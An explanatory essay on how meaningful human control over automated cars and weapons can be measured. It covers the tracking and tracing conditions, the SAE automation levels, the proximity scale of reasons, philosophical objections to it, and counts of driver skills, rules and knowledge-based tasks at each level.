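# Measuring human control with tracking and tracing metrics, from automated driving to weapons

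## The two conditions behind the metrics

People have meaningful human control over an automated system when they remain in control of what it does, and responsible for it, even when nobody operates it directly. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets after launch without human intervention. Researchers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots and hiring software. Philosophers at Delft University of Technology divided it into two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the right human reasons. Tracing requires somebody behind the system to understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. A wider Delft group then tried to express both conditions as numbers for partly automated cars.

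### From weapons to cars

In March 2013 the British government told parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. Two years earlier, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensor data. The note said such firing would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the laws of war. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from a British campaign group, contrasted the two statements. Somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" excludes very little. The group therefore demanded *meaningful* control over each individual attack. Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target, the context and the weapon's effects, and would be accountable for the outcome. An operator would also have to start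 the attack by a positive action.

Article 36 (2016) later reduced the case to two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, with no real awareness of what is going on, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. "Meaningful" control requires more than this, and the group deliberately left how much more to negotiation.

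That openness also leaves room for disagreement about what the phrase requires. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credited Article 36 with coining the phrase but asked whether people were to control the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack. It also called "meaningful" an inherently subjective word. Some people take control to mean that an operator makes every targeting decision, while others would accept sound design and predictable behaviour with no operator. States have not settled the matter. Foulkes (2026), in *Killer robots* for the American broadcaster NPR, reported that talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without binding rules on autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak agreement to opposition from big arms producers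 such as the United States and Russia.

Partly automated cars raise a civilian version of the problem. Engineers sort them by the SAE levels, a six-step classification from the standards body SAE International. The classification relies on the operational design domain, the conditions (certain roads, speeds or weather) for which the makers designed the system.

| SAE level | What the automation does | What the person in the driver's seat does |
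|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Still counts as the driver; supervises constantly |
| 3 | Drives within its operational design domain | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives within that domain and needs no takeover there | Travels as a passenger within the domain |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Travels as a passenger |

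Automation levels 2 and 3 are the awkward ones. A driver at level 2 does much less but remains just as accountable, and the remaining job is to watch a machine that mostly works properly, which people are notably bad at. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) connects this to what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where people blame drivers, and the law may hold them liable, for something they could not control.

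The opposite failure is a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and nobody can fittingly bear responsibility for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the worry in 2004 about machines that learn. Fair blame presupposes that a person could have predicted and controlled the event, and a learning system can take away both. Santoni de Sio and colleagues adopt a finer classification with four kinds of gap:

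- **Culpability:** nobody deserves the blame.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved cannot understand or explain to others what the system did.
- **Public accountability:** officials cannot give such an explanation to the forum they answer to.
- **Active responsibility:** people cannot meet their obligations about the system's behaviour in the first place.

The last kind exists before any crash, which is part of the reason to measure control in advance. The term has two senses, however. Santoni de Sio and colleagues include cases where responsibility is merely difficult to attribute, whereas Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, reserves the term for cases where no moral agent is responsible. Confusion after an accident is evidence of a gap in the first sense but not necessarily in the second, since a thorough inquiry might still find the responsible person.

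### Tracking and tracing

By 2018 the demand for meaningful human control was popular, but nobody could say exactly what it required of a designer. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) borrowed an answer from the philosophy of free will. They drew mainly on *Responsibility and Control* (1998), in which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person is responsible for an ordinary action only if they have "guidance control", which has two parts.

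The first part is that the process leading to the action responds to reasons. Given a strong reason to act otherwise, it would lead the agent to recognise that reason and act differently in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in need of help in the street but cannot make himself go out does not meet this requirement. The second part is that the process is the agent's own. Somebody who settles an important question by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin and cannot blame it afterwards. Victims of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not their own.

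Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control from a single mind to a chain of people and machines. They treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act, so the two parts of guidance control become two conditions on the people and machines together. Fischer and Ravizza's theory suits this purpose because it does not base responsibility on an uncaused power of human choice. If it did, nobody would be responsible for any decision passed to a machine.

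**Tracking.** A system under meaningful human control must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Applied to a car and a cyclist, the condition has two halves:

- if there were a cyclist ahead, and so a reason to slow down, the car would slow down;
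- if there were no such reason, it would not slow down on that account.

Both halves concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a good driving record does not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very accurately. It had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. To measure tracking, researchers have to vary the circumstances and see whether the behaviour varies with the reasons.

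The **tracing** condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The name refers to how philosophers treat the drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because the crash traces back to an earlier, sober choice to drink. With an automated system, someone else may have made the earlier choice, such as an engineer, an inspector or a commander.

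The phrase "in a position to understand" can be read loosely enough to cover a driver who has the car's manual but has not read it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to require more. Discussing military commanders, they argue that a strict legal duty is not enough if commanders lack the training and experience to perceive the system's actions as their own. The same driver would score quite differently on a test of what they could have learned than on a test of what they actually understand.

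Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly. In the weapons debate, this puts the Delft account between two camps. One insists that an operator decide on each attack shortly before it happens, and the other holds that proper NATO targeting procedures can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second camp that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that existing procedures give commanders the understanding that tracing requires.

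### One car, two ways to fail

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, describe a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. The manufacturer advertises this heavily. The driver must nevertheless supervise at all times and take over on request, and the car does not check whether the driver is paying attention. (They call it "conditionally automated", the usual label for level 3, although constant supervision is a level 2 duty. Buyers could be forgiven for some confusion.)

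Suppose first that, throughout its operational design domain, the car slows for cyclists, obeys the traffic rules and gives way when it should, and that it would still do so if the traffic were different. It then meets the tracking condition for those reasons and those conditions. But the owner, who is responsible for the car's use, believed the advertising, misunderstands what the car can do and sees the supervision rule as a legal formality. The engineers know precisely where the system breaks down, but assume that whatever happens on the road is the driver's business. The tracing condition fails because nobody both understands the car and feels responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a military equivalent, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who overestimate the weapon.

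Suppose a test engineer is driving a car that cannot tell a white truck from a bright sky. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a fatal 2016 crash of this sort. The engineer knows about the defect and accepts that she would have to answer for a collision, so the tracing condition holds. Yet the truck gives everyone concerned an excellent reason to want the car to brake, and the car would not brake, so tracking fails on the reason that matters most. Because she knows about the defect, the engineer may be able to grab the wheel in time, in which case the driver and car together respond to the truck even though the software alone does not. Whether tracking fails therefore depends on what counts as "the system", and anyone designing a metric has to define that before calculating a score.

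### Control by degrees

Santoni de Sio and colleagues treat both conditions as matters of degree. A system tracks reasons more or less well, and a person has more or less of the skill, knowledge and moral awareness that tracing requires. Several people can each satisfy the conditions to a different extent. The campaign group Article 36 had already written of an "extent" of human control. It argued that in environments of equal complexity, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is under less control, which allows weapons to be ranked but provides no units for measuring control.

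Control that comes in degrees can in principle be measured, but the theory does not say whose reasons count, which of their reasons count, or how much responsiveness is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge these gaps, and one of their own examples shows how much depends on whose reasons count. A commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. They judge that this weapon *does* satisfy tracking, because it responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are. If the legislature's reasons counted instead, the same weapon would fail. For cars, they suggest that the system should always follow the public traffic rules and sometimes unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. That is a sensible starting point, but it is a normative choice that researchers cannot settle with data on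 the car's behaviour.

The 2018 account refers to moral reasons. In later Delft work, Santoni de Sio and colleagues include all of an agent's intentions, goals and plans that might carry moral weight. This makes the condition easier to work with, since researchers can ask drivers about their plans or observe them, but it also increases the number of reasons that can conflict.

How much control is enough may also depend on the setting. A care robot should arguably respond more readily to a user's distress than a robot in a shop. Tracking can also improve without any change to the machine. If a car handles cyclists badly, for example, giving them a separate lane avoids the problem. A score therefore describes a car on particular roads under particular rules, and may not carry over to other roads.

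The measurement project ran at Delft from 2017 to 2021, funded by the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research. Its philosophers worked on the definition of control and its link to moral and legal responsibility, its psychologists on what drivers are able and motivated to do, and its traffic engineers on how control could be maintained in mixed traffic. They consulted car manufacturers, insurers and driver-licensing authorities. For tracking, they produced a proximity scale, which orders people and their reasons by closeness to the car's behaviour. They also produced an evaluation cascade for tracing, a table of ratings that ends in a single score. Most applications were limited to desk research and simulation.

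Santoni de Sio and colleagues want criteria as close as possible to something scientifically measurable, but concede that notions such as responsibility and reason-responsiveness are "destined to maintain a qualitative element". That seems right, but the project is still viable. Psychologists assign numbers to pain and trust, which are hardly less qualitative. Because of this qualitative element, researchers need to check what conclusions each number can support.

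### What a number has to live up to

Suppose two engineers rate how well a driver understands a lane-keeping system, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (fully). These ratings form an **ordinal scale**. A 4 ranks above a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. On an **interval scale**, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured.

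The distinction determines which calculations make sense. Suppose car A scores 1 for the driver's understanding and 5 for the driver's sense of responsibility, while car B scores 3 for both. Both cars average 3. But on an ordinal scale only the order matters, so the top category could be labelled 9 instead of 5, which would raise car A's average to 5 and leave car B's at 3. Taking the lower of the two ratings avoids this dependence on labels, because car A ranks below car B under any labels that keep the order. This method still assumes that a 3 for understanding is comparable to a 3 for responsibility, and that assumption needs to be justified.

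**Reliability** asks whether the measurement repeats. Do two raters who look at the same car give the same score, and does one rater give it again a month later? Raw agreement flatters the raters, since some of it would occur by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and pₑ the share expected by chance. Raters who agree on 70% of cases when chance alone would give 50% have a kappa of 0.4, well short of the 1 that marks perfect agreement. A score that rests on one team's judgement, with no second set of raters, has no known reliability of this kind.

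A metric has **validity** if it measures what it is named after. A questionnaire on how well drivers understand their car could give very steady results and still measure their confidence, which misleading advertising also raises. Researchers can check a thermometer against a better instrument, but they have none for meaningful human control, so they have to look for indirect signs, such as whether low scores go with failed takeovers or whether scores match careful judgements about who was responsible for a crash. Even good results on both would not settle whose reasons a car should follow. Two groups that disagree about this could measure the same car competently and report different tracking scores without either making a measurement error.

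## Ranking reasons and people by closeness to the behaviour

A tracking score needs a list of the reasons that a car should respond to, and that list is long even for one turn of the wheel. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, to get home, to go to bed early and ultimately to do well at work the next day. The road authority has its own reasons for where cars may turn. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, proposed ordering all such reasons by how closely each bears on what the system does, and called this order the proximity scale. They feared that without a shared framework, designers would choose the "relevant" reasons arbitrarily.

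### From Michon's levels to the proximity scale

Their starting point was a model from traffic psychology. In 1985 John Michon divided driving into three levels:

- **Strategic:** planning the trip, such as choosing a destination and a route.
- **Tactical:** manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or overtaking.
- **Operational:** steering, braking and accelerating.

Higher levels constrain lower ones. For example, a driver who plans to take the next exit has to change lanes, and to do that has to turn the wheel.

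On this model, an agent controls a car to the extent that the car responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find this too weak because software could count as the controller, although nobody can hold software responsible. A person could also count as in control merely because the car is heading for the right address, even if they don't understand how it gets there. Michon's levels cover only the driver, whereas tracking may involve the reasons of legislators and road designers.

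To include people other than the driver, they drew on the philosophy of action. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe observed that intentions lie at different distances from action. Somebody may open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to see a film tonight without having done anything about it yet. For Anscombe, intentions matter mainly because they explain what behaviour means, not because they cause it. This view suits automation because the person whose reason explains a manoeuvre may not have touched the controls.

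Michael Bratman added an account of plans. Distal intentions concern the future and usually belong to larger plans. They resist reconsideration and push a person's other intentions towards consistency. Proximal intentions concern what the person is doing now. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are reasons too, because they coordinate narrower intentions much as plans do. Combining these ideas with Michon's levels gives an order from distal to proximal:

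1. society's values and norms;
2. the laws and regulations of governments;
3. the driver's plan for the trip;
4. the driver's intended manoeuvre;
5. the driver's present intention to steer, brake or accelerate.

The five classes are a convenience, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat the scale as continuous and only the relative position of two reasons matters. That position depends on time and complexity. A distal reason typically applies over a longer period and has more parts. For example, "drive home" breaks down into roads, turns and changes of speed, while "brake now" does not break down further. Distal reasons affect the wheels only through more proximal ones. Only the relative timing of reasons matters, so a delay that applies to all of them equally does not change their order. An example is the wait of about 14 minutes before a vehicle on Mars responds to someone steering it from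 Earth.

People can also hold a distal reason without any proximal ones. A train passenger, for example, plans to reach a city but has no intentions about the train's speed. Passengers in automated cars may be in much the same position.

The scale helps to identify which reasons a system failed to respond to. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the car was responsive to the driver's proximal intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it did not respond to his plan to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry, and it did not react to his inattention by, for example, slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful human control. Better automation could improve tracking if it serves the right reasons.

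### One cyclist, several reasons

Several studies use the case of a car stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) modelled a policymaker who wants cars to keep to their lane, a cyclist who wants to ride safely and comfortably, and a driver who wants to arrive quickly. *CARE-Drive* (2026) uses the same situation to test whether vision-language models, which process images together with text, respond to conflicting human reasons.

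A fuller list also includes society's interest in safety and the driver's narrower intentions. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) gives the example of a driver who wants a smooth lane change, in which case the car should change lanes in a way the driver considers smooth. Tracking concerns what would happen in other circumstances, so each reason also needs a contrasting case.

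| Position | Agent | Reason | Behaviour that would count as tracking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most distal | Society | Nobody should get hurt | The car does not pull out when a vehicle is coming; it would on a clear road |
| Distal | Policymaker | Cars should keep to their lane | The car stays in its lane where the rule applies; it may cross where the rule does not |
| Strategic | Driver | Arrive on time | The car seeks a chance to pass after following for a while; it would wait longer for a driver in no hurry |
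| Tactical | Driver | Overtake smoothly | The car moves out and back gently; it would stay behind if the driver did not want to pass |
| Roughly tactical | Cyclist | Have no car close behind or alongside | The car drops back or leaves a wide gap; it would do neither if the cyclist were not there |
| Most proximal | Driver | Steer left now | The car goes left when the driver turns the wheel left, and would not if the driver held it straight |

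The cyclist is hard to place because their wish is immediate and simple, which makes it proximal, but they are not operating the car. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) treats pedestrians and drivers at a zebra crossing as similarly proximal, and the table places the cyclist on the same basis.

"A while" and "close" need numbers before anyone can test a car. Suryana and colleagues assume that a driver tolerates following within 12 metres for 10 seconds, and that a cyclist tolerates having a car within 8 metres for 5 seconds. They based these limits on earlier studies of drivers and cyclists.

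No single manoeuvre satisfies every row. Staying in the lane suits the policymaker but frustrates the driver. The cyclist has reasons on both sides, since a close pass and a car lingering behind are both unpleasant. Suryana and colleagues score each party's satisfaction from 0 to 1, and the car reconsiders its path when any score falls below 0.7. They state that this trigger "does not resolve value conflicts". The car still has to choose a path, and in their simulation it crossed into the oncoming lane, against the policymaker's reasons.

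### Branches for tracking and tracing, and rows for cars and roads

*A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving* (Calvert and Mecacci, 2020) breaks both conditions of meaningful human control into parts that an engineer might model. Its tracking taxonomy has one branch for agents, from the driver to society, and another for reasons, ordered by how close they are to the behaviour. A driver's wish to take an off-ramp is a tactical reason. Regulations are near the distal end, as are the moral values and norms they usually come from.

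Their tracing taxonomy has two main branches. "Knowledge and capacity" covers what a person has learned and what they can do. Knowledge comes from formal training such as driving lessons, from informal sources such as the car's manual, and from experience, which may be active or passive, regular or irregular. Capacity depends on the kind of task, which can again be described with Michon's levels. For example, somebody may be good at planning a route but poor at an emergency swerve. The other branch, "moral awareness", requires a person to know generally accepted values and to understand and accept their responsibility for what the system does.

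These lists are far wider than the equations Calvert and Mecacci built on them. The researchers included one tactical reason and one strategic reason, and assumed that the people involved already understood their roles. They left out norms, values and law because of their "immense complexity". The omission is understandable for a first model, but it removes the distal half of the scale, which was the main addition to Michon.

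Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, widened the scale in another direction. After reviewing automation in aviation, shipping and metros, they concluded that control depends on the whole system. Driverless metros, for example, owe much of their safety to separate tracks, platform doors and control rooms. Their integrated system proximity framework therefore adds the vehicle and the infrastructure to the human scale:

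| Category | Distal human reasons enter through | Proximal human reasons enter through | Examples of control components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Policymaking | Driving | Policymakers, designers, drivers |
| Vehicle | The operational design domain and vehicle law | The goals and limits in the control software | Messages from other vehicles and roadside units; driver assistance |
| Infrastructure | Road design and guidelines on what automated cars need | The goals and limits in digital traffic systems | Traffic management centres; traffic lights, markings and signs |

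In this framework, cars and roads have no reasons of their own, only those that people embed in them. Calvert and colleagues therefore replaced the label "human agents" with "system control components", which can also cover a traffic light. On the cyclist's road, a planner could add a cycle lane, a manufacturer could exclude narrow roads from the operational design domain, and a programmer could set a minimum passing distance. Each change would improve tracking of the cyclist's reason without requiring more of the driver.

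The framework also covers change over time. A driver or the driving software may learn from a near miss and keep a larger distance afterwards, which Calvert and colleagues call implicit proximal updating. In explicit distal updating, somebody outside the car makes the change, for example when a crash leads the manufacturer to revise the software. They advise designers to match the software's embedded reasons to human reasons and to add a safety buffer, such as extra time for a takeover. The advice is useful, but they give no unit for the buffer and no method for setting its size.

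### The scale as a measure

The proximity scale is at best ordinal. It ranks a plan to get home as more distal than an intention to brake, but it has no unit, such as a metre or a second, for stating how far apart they are. So "unit of measurement", as Mecacci and colleagues call proximity, is too strong a term. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves write that proximity is "not meant to be an absolute value".

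Even the order can be undefined, because proximity has several components. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use time and complexity, while Calvert and Mecacci describe closeness in time and space. These components often agree, but they can conflict. A speed limit that a council set ten years ago is older than a commuter's plan for the day, but the plan is more complex. A remote operator who brakes a car from another city is close to the behaviour in time but far from it in space. Without a rule for combining the components, such cases have no definite order.

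The literature places safety at several positions on the scale. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat arriving home safely as a distal plan. Calvert and Mecacci classify the general moral intention not to cause an accident as tactical and the wish for a short trip as strategic, which makes haste more distal than safety. For Suryana and colleagues, road safety is also the policymaker's reason for the lane rule. Calvert and colleagues concede that the exact position of some components is open to discussion, but say that it is "not critical". That is fair if the scale is a way of sorting a checklist, but not if anything depends on the ranking.

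Quite a lot depends on it once reasons conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a sample policy with two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

They illustrate it with two drivers who come upon a wrecked car at night. Lucy is steering by hand in fog and cannot see the wreck. Her car swerves around it, because her plan to get home safely overrides her intention to drive straight on. John knows that he ought to stop and help, but would rather go home. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and assist. The duty to rescue is more distal than his plan, so it wins. (It would be interesting to see the sales figures for this car.)

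Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on the policy and say a different one might favour the driver's freedom. The same ranking therefore supports opposite behaviour. Behind the cyclist, a car that puts distal reasons first waits for as long as the lane rule applies, while one that puts the driver's reasons first overtakes. If applied to Calvert and Mecacci's classification, the two rules would even let haste override safety, which nobody intends.

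A reason's closeness to the behaviour therefore doesn't determine its importance. Mecacci and colleagues face this problem in their zebra crossing example, where they arrange the parties in a pyramid, with pedestrians at the bottom, then drivers, vehicle designers and the road authority. The system serves the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of the levels above. A pedestrian who crosses lawfully has priority, while one who steps out only to hold up traffic loses it, although the car must still not hit them. Pedestrians and drivers are about equally close to the behaviour, so closeness cannot explain why pedestrians come first. Mecacci and colleagues acknowledge that this is "just a normative decision".

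The scale also does not supply weights. If someone numbered the five classes from 1 to 5 and multiplied each tracking score by its class number, so that distal reasons counted for more, the result would depend on arbitrary labels, as averages of ordinal ratings do. Calvert and Mecacci gave their two reasons equal weight and acknowledged that this was arbitrary.

A more basic limit is that a reason's position in the ranking doesn't indicate how well a car responds to it. That has to be measured separately for each reason.

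### Which reasons, and whose?

Veluwenkamp raises a problem that would remain even if the scale had units and weights, which is that "reason" has two meanings. A *motivating* reason is the consideration on which somebody acts, and on a common account it consists of a belief and a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If the forecast was wrong, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

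The entries on the proximity scale are mostly intentions, plans, goals and values. Veluwenkamp says that, strictly speaking, these are not reasons, and that an agent's plans can conflict with the reasons the agent actually has. Suppose the driver behind the cyclist is rushing to a meeting that, unknown to him, has been cancelled. A car that overtakes to save time responds to his motivating reason, but he has no normative reason to hurry.

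Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, drawing on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, on which the Delft account is based. In that theory, a person with an irresistible addiction lacks the control needed for responsibility. The addict still acts on motivating reasons, such as a desire for the drug and a belief that taking it will satisfy that desire, but cannot act on the good reasons for stopping. If responsiveness to motivating reasons were enough, the addict would count as in control.

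Motivating and normative reasons both occur at every position on the scale, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) also hold in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. A driver can be wrong about a career plan, at the distal end, as easily as about a turn, at the proximal end. The scale therefore doesn't separate the two kinds by putting motivating reasons at the proximal end and normative ones at the distal end. Veluwenkamp keeps the scale but wants its entries restated as normative reasons.

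This seems right as philosophy, but it makes measurement harder. Researchers can ask drivers what they intend, but drivers cannot report reasons they are unaware of. The two readings can also give opposite scores. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that the weapon in the commander's unlawful attack satisfied tracking, but it would fail on the normative reading, assuming there was no good reason for the attack.

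The second half of Veluwenkamp's objection concerns responsibility. Some reasons are *agent-relative*: I have a reason to visit my mother because she is my mother. Others are *agent-neutral*: if the reason for the visit is the happiness it produces, anybody who could produce as much has an equally strong reason. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are of this neutral kind. Veluwenkamp then argues as follows:

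1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are the people in control.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, no set of reasons belongs to one person rather than another, so tracking cannot play that part.
4. The account is therefore incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

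In the cyclist's case, the danger of a close pass gives the driver, the programmer and the policymaker the same reason to want a wide gap. A car that leaves a wide gap responds to the reasons of all three, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which of them was in control. The "agent" column of the table would add no information in that row.

Veluwenkamp sees three options for defenders of the account. They could reject agent-neutral reasons, which would put them at odds with most forms of consequentialism. They could settle for motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, and lose the support of the theories of responsibility that made the account plausible. Or they could assign responsibility using tracing instead of tracking. He prefers this last option, which has the practical advantage that a tracking score would describe how the system behaves without implying whom to blame.

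Baum and colleagues defend a version of the first route for AI agents, such as a program that handles a research leader's correspondence. They argue that reasons attach to people through their roles. A duty of confidentiality binds the research leader as a member of her institution, even if its ultimate justification is agent-neutral, so the program tracks *her* reasons. They accept that this limits the account to cases where somebody occupies a suitable role. In road traffic, several roles may carry a duty to protect the cyclist, so the reply would often identify a group of responsible people without settling how much responsibility each of them bears.

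Before Veluwenkamp's paper appeared, Delft researchers had treated the choice of which reasons to track as a decision for society. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call it a normative question on which "reasonable persons and policy-makers may disagree", and they offer the scale as a tool for those who have to decide. Mecacci and colleagues say the theory does not settle which values should come first. They add that manufacturers lack the authority to legalise common traffic violations by building cars that imitate them.

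This division of labour is sensible, and it gives researchers something definite to test against. It does not fully answer Veluwenkamp's objection, because a legislature can be as wrong about what reasons there are as Alida was about the weather. A tracking score would then measure conformity with a public decision, and it would change when the decision did. One expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) expected the car to overtake because British law permits passing a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. In a country without that exception, the same manoeuvre would get a lower score.

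## Task counts and expert ratings

The proximity scale is used mainly for tracking. For tracing, the Delft researchers produced two scores without using drivers or a simulator. The first is a count of what a driver must be able to do at each level of automation. The second is the evaluation cascade, in which an assessor rates the driver, the designers and anyone else involved, and combines the ratings into a single number from 0 to 5.

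### Counting what drivers have to do

Holding a car in its lane takes an experienced driver no thought, whereas a first skid takes a good deal. To separate such cases, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, used a classification that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983:

- **Skill-based behaviour** runs without conscious attention, like keeping to the lane.
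- **Rule-based behaviour** follows a rule or procedure that the person has learned and consciously recalls, such as who goes first at a junction.
- **Knowledge-based behaviour** takes over in unfamiliar situations. The person has to plan, weigh up the options and piece together a response from similar past experiences.

The term "knowledge-based" is confusing because it refers to what people do when they do not already know what to do. The three types describe how somebody performs a task, so a task can change type. Changing gear takes conscious effort in a first driving lesson and none a year later. Without practice, a task can start to require conscious effort again, which becomes important at level 3.

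Heikoop and colleagues crossed the three types with the six SAE levels in a table of 18 cells. Each cell gives the number of behaviours of that type that driving at that level may require. Their reference driver has just passed a driving test in Europe, and so represents the minimum that the authorities demand of every driver.

For manual driving, the researchers extracted 128 separate skills from a 2006 document on harmonising driving tests by CIECA, an international association of driver-testing authorities. The document covers seven categories, from checking the oil and tyres to merging into traffic. The rules came from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, including its later amendments on automation. The researchers found 151 main rules in the 37 articles that concern drivers and divided them into 254 rules. These range from general duties, such as not endangering others, to limits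 on the size of a load.

Nobody had a list of knowledge-based behaviours, which is hardly surprising, since it would have to list what people do in situations they have not met before. The researchers turned to descriptions of advanced driving courses in several European countries, on the grounds that these courses train people for unfamiliar situations. They removed whatever the other two lists already covered, split up the broader items and arrived at 65. Examples are handling a car that oversteers and steering predictively. Most of the list concerns situations that arise from the road, the traffic, the surroundings or the car, but the researchers had to add a fifth category for the driver's own conduct. (The sources for individual entries include driving-school websites, one of them a guide to surviving "killer curves".)

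| SAE level | Skills | Rules | Knowledge-based behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1 | 127 to 114 | 255 to 250 | 65 to 81 |
| 2 | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3 | 114 to 43 | 250 to 66 (69 after an accident) | 81 to 34 (uncertain) |
| 4 | 40 to 0 (uncertain) | 51 to 29 (uncertain) | 0 or unknown |
| 5 | 39 to 0 (uncertain) | 29 to 0 (uncertain) | 0 (uncertain) |

The counts are ranges because two cars at the same level can do very different things. Heikoop and colleagues found little literature on level 1, so they listed eight driver-assistance systems then on sale and judged which behaviours each one would take over. Automatic emergency braking takes over one skill, while adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, takes over several skills and the Convention's rules on speed and following distance. The researchers also treated SAE's definitions of the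 driver's role as additional rules, which is presumably why the count of rules can reach 255.

Knowledge-based behaviour increases at these levels because a driver now has to coordinate with the system, understand which of them is doing what, and judge when it is safe to attend to something else. For level 2, the researchers took the most extreme values from level 1, which gives 114 skills, 250 rules and 81 knowledge-based behaviours.

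The three counts add up to 447 for manual driving and 445 for level 2, where the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself. Heikoop and colleagues rightly do not add the counts together, because a sum treats every item as equal. The change in each count is more informative. At level 2, the driver needs 14 fewer skills and 4 fewer rules but 16 more knowledge-based behaviours, so assistance replaces some habits with tasks that require thought.

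Automation also starts by taking over accelerating and braking, which most people already do well. Heikoop and colleagues would prefer to start with tasks people do badly, such as parallel parking, but they concede that these tend to be hard to program too.

### The mismatch at level 3

A level 3 system drives by itself within its operational design domain, so the counts depend heavily on the size of that domain. If the system works only in traffic jams, its driver may still need everything that level 2 requires. If it works almost everywhere, the driver needs only 43 skills, mainly for checks before departure, such as whether the lights work and the windows are clean. The driver must also still follow 66 rules on matters such as registration and loading, and three more after an accident. The researchers estimate that 34 knowledge-based behaviours remain, which concern the car itself and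 the driver's understanding of their own behaviour.

The driver must still take over when the system prompts them. Heikoop and colleagues read this as a requirement to perform as if driving a manual car, with all 128 skills. Everyday use may exercise as few as 43 of them. In that case, the driver needs the other 85 at short notice, in the situations that the automation could not handle.

Unused skills also deteriorate. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how people lose practice at the tasks that automation leaves to them in an emergency, which she called one of the "ironies of automation". In Rasmussen's terms, skill-based tasks become knowledge-based again, and the driver has to think through what they used to do without thinking. The figure of 34 is then too low, because it leaves out every skill and rule that has decayed in this way. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that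 the human fallback role appears "misplaced".

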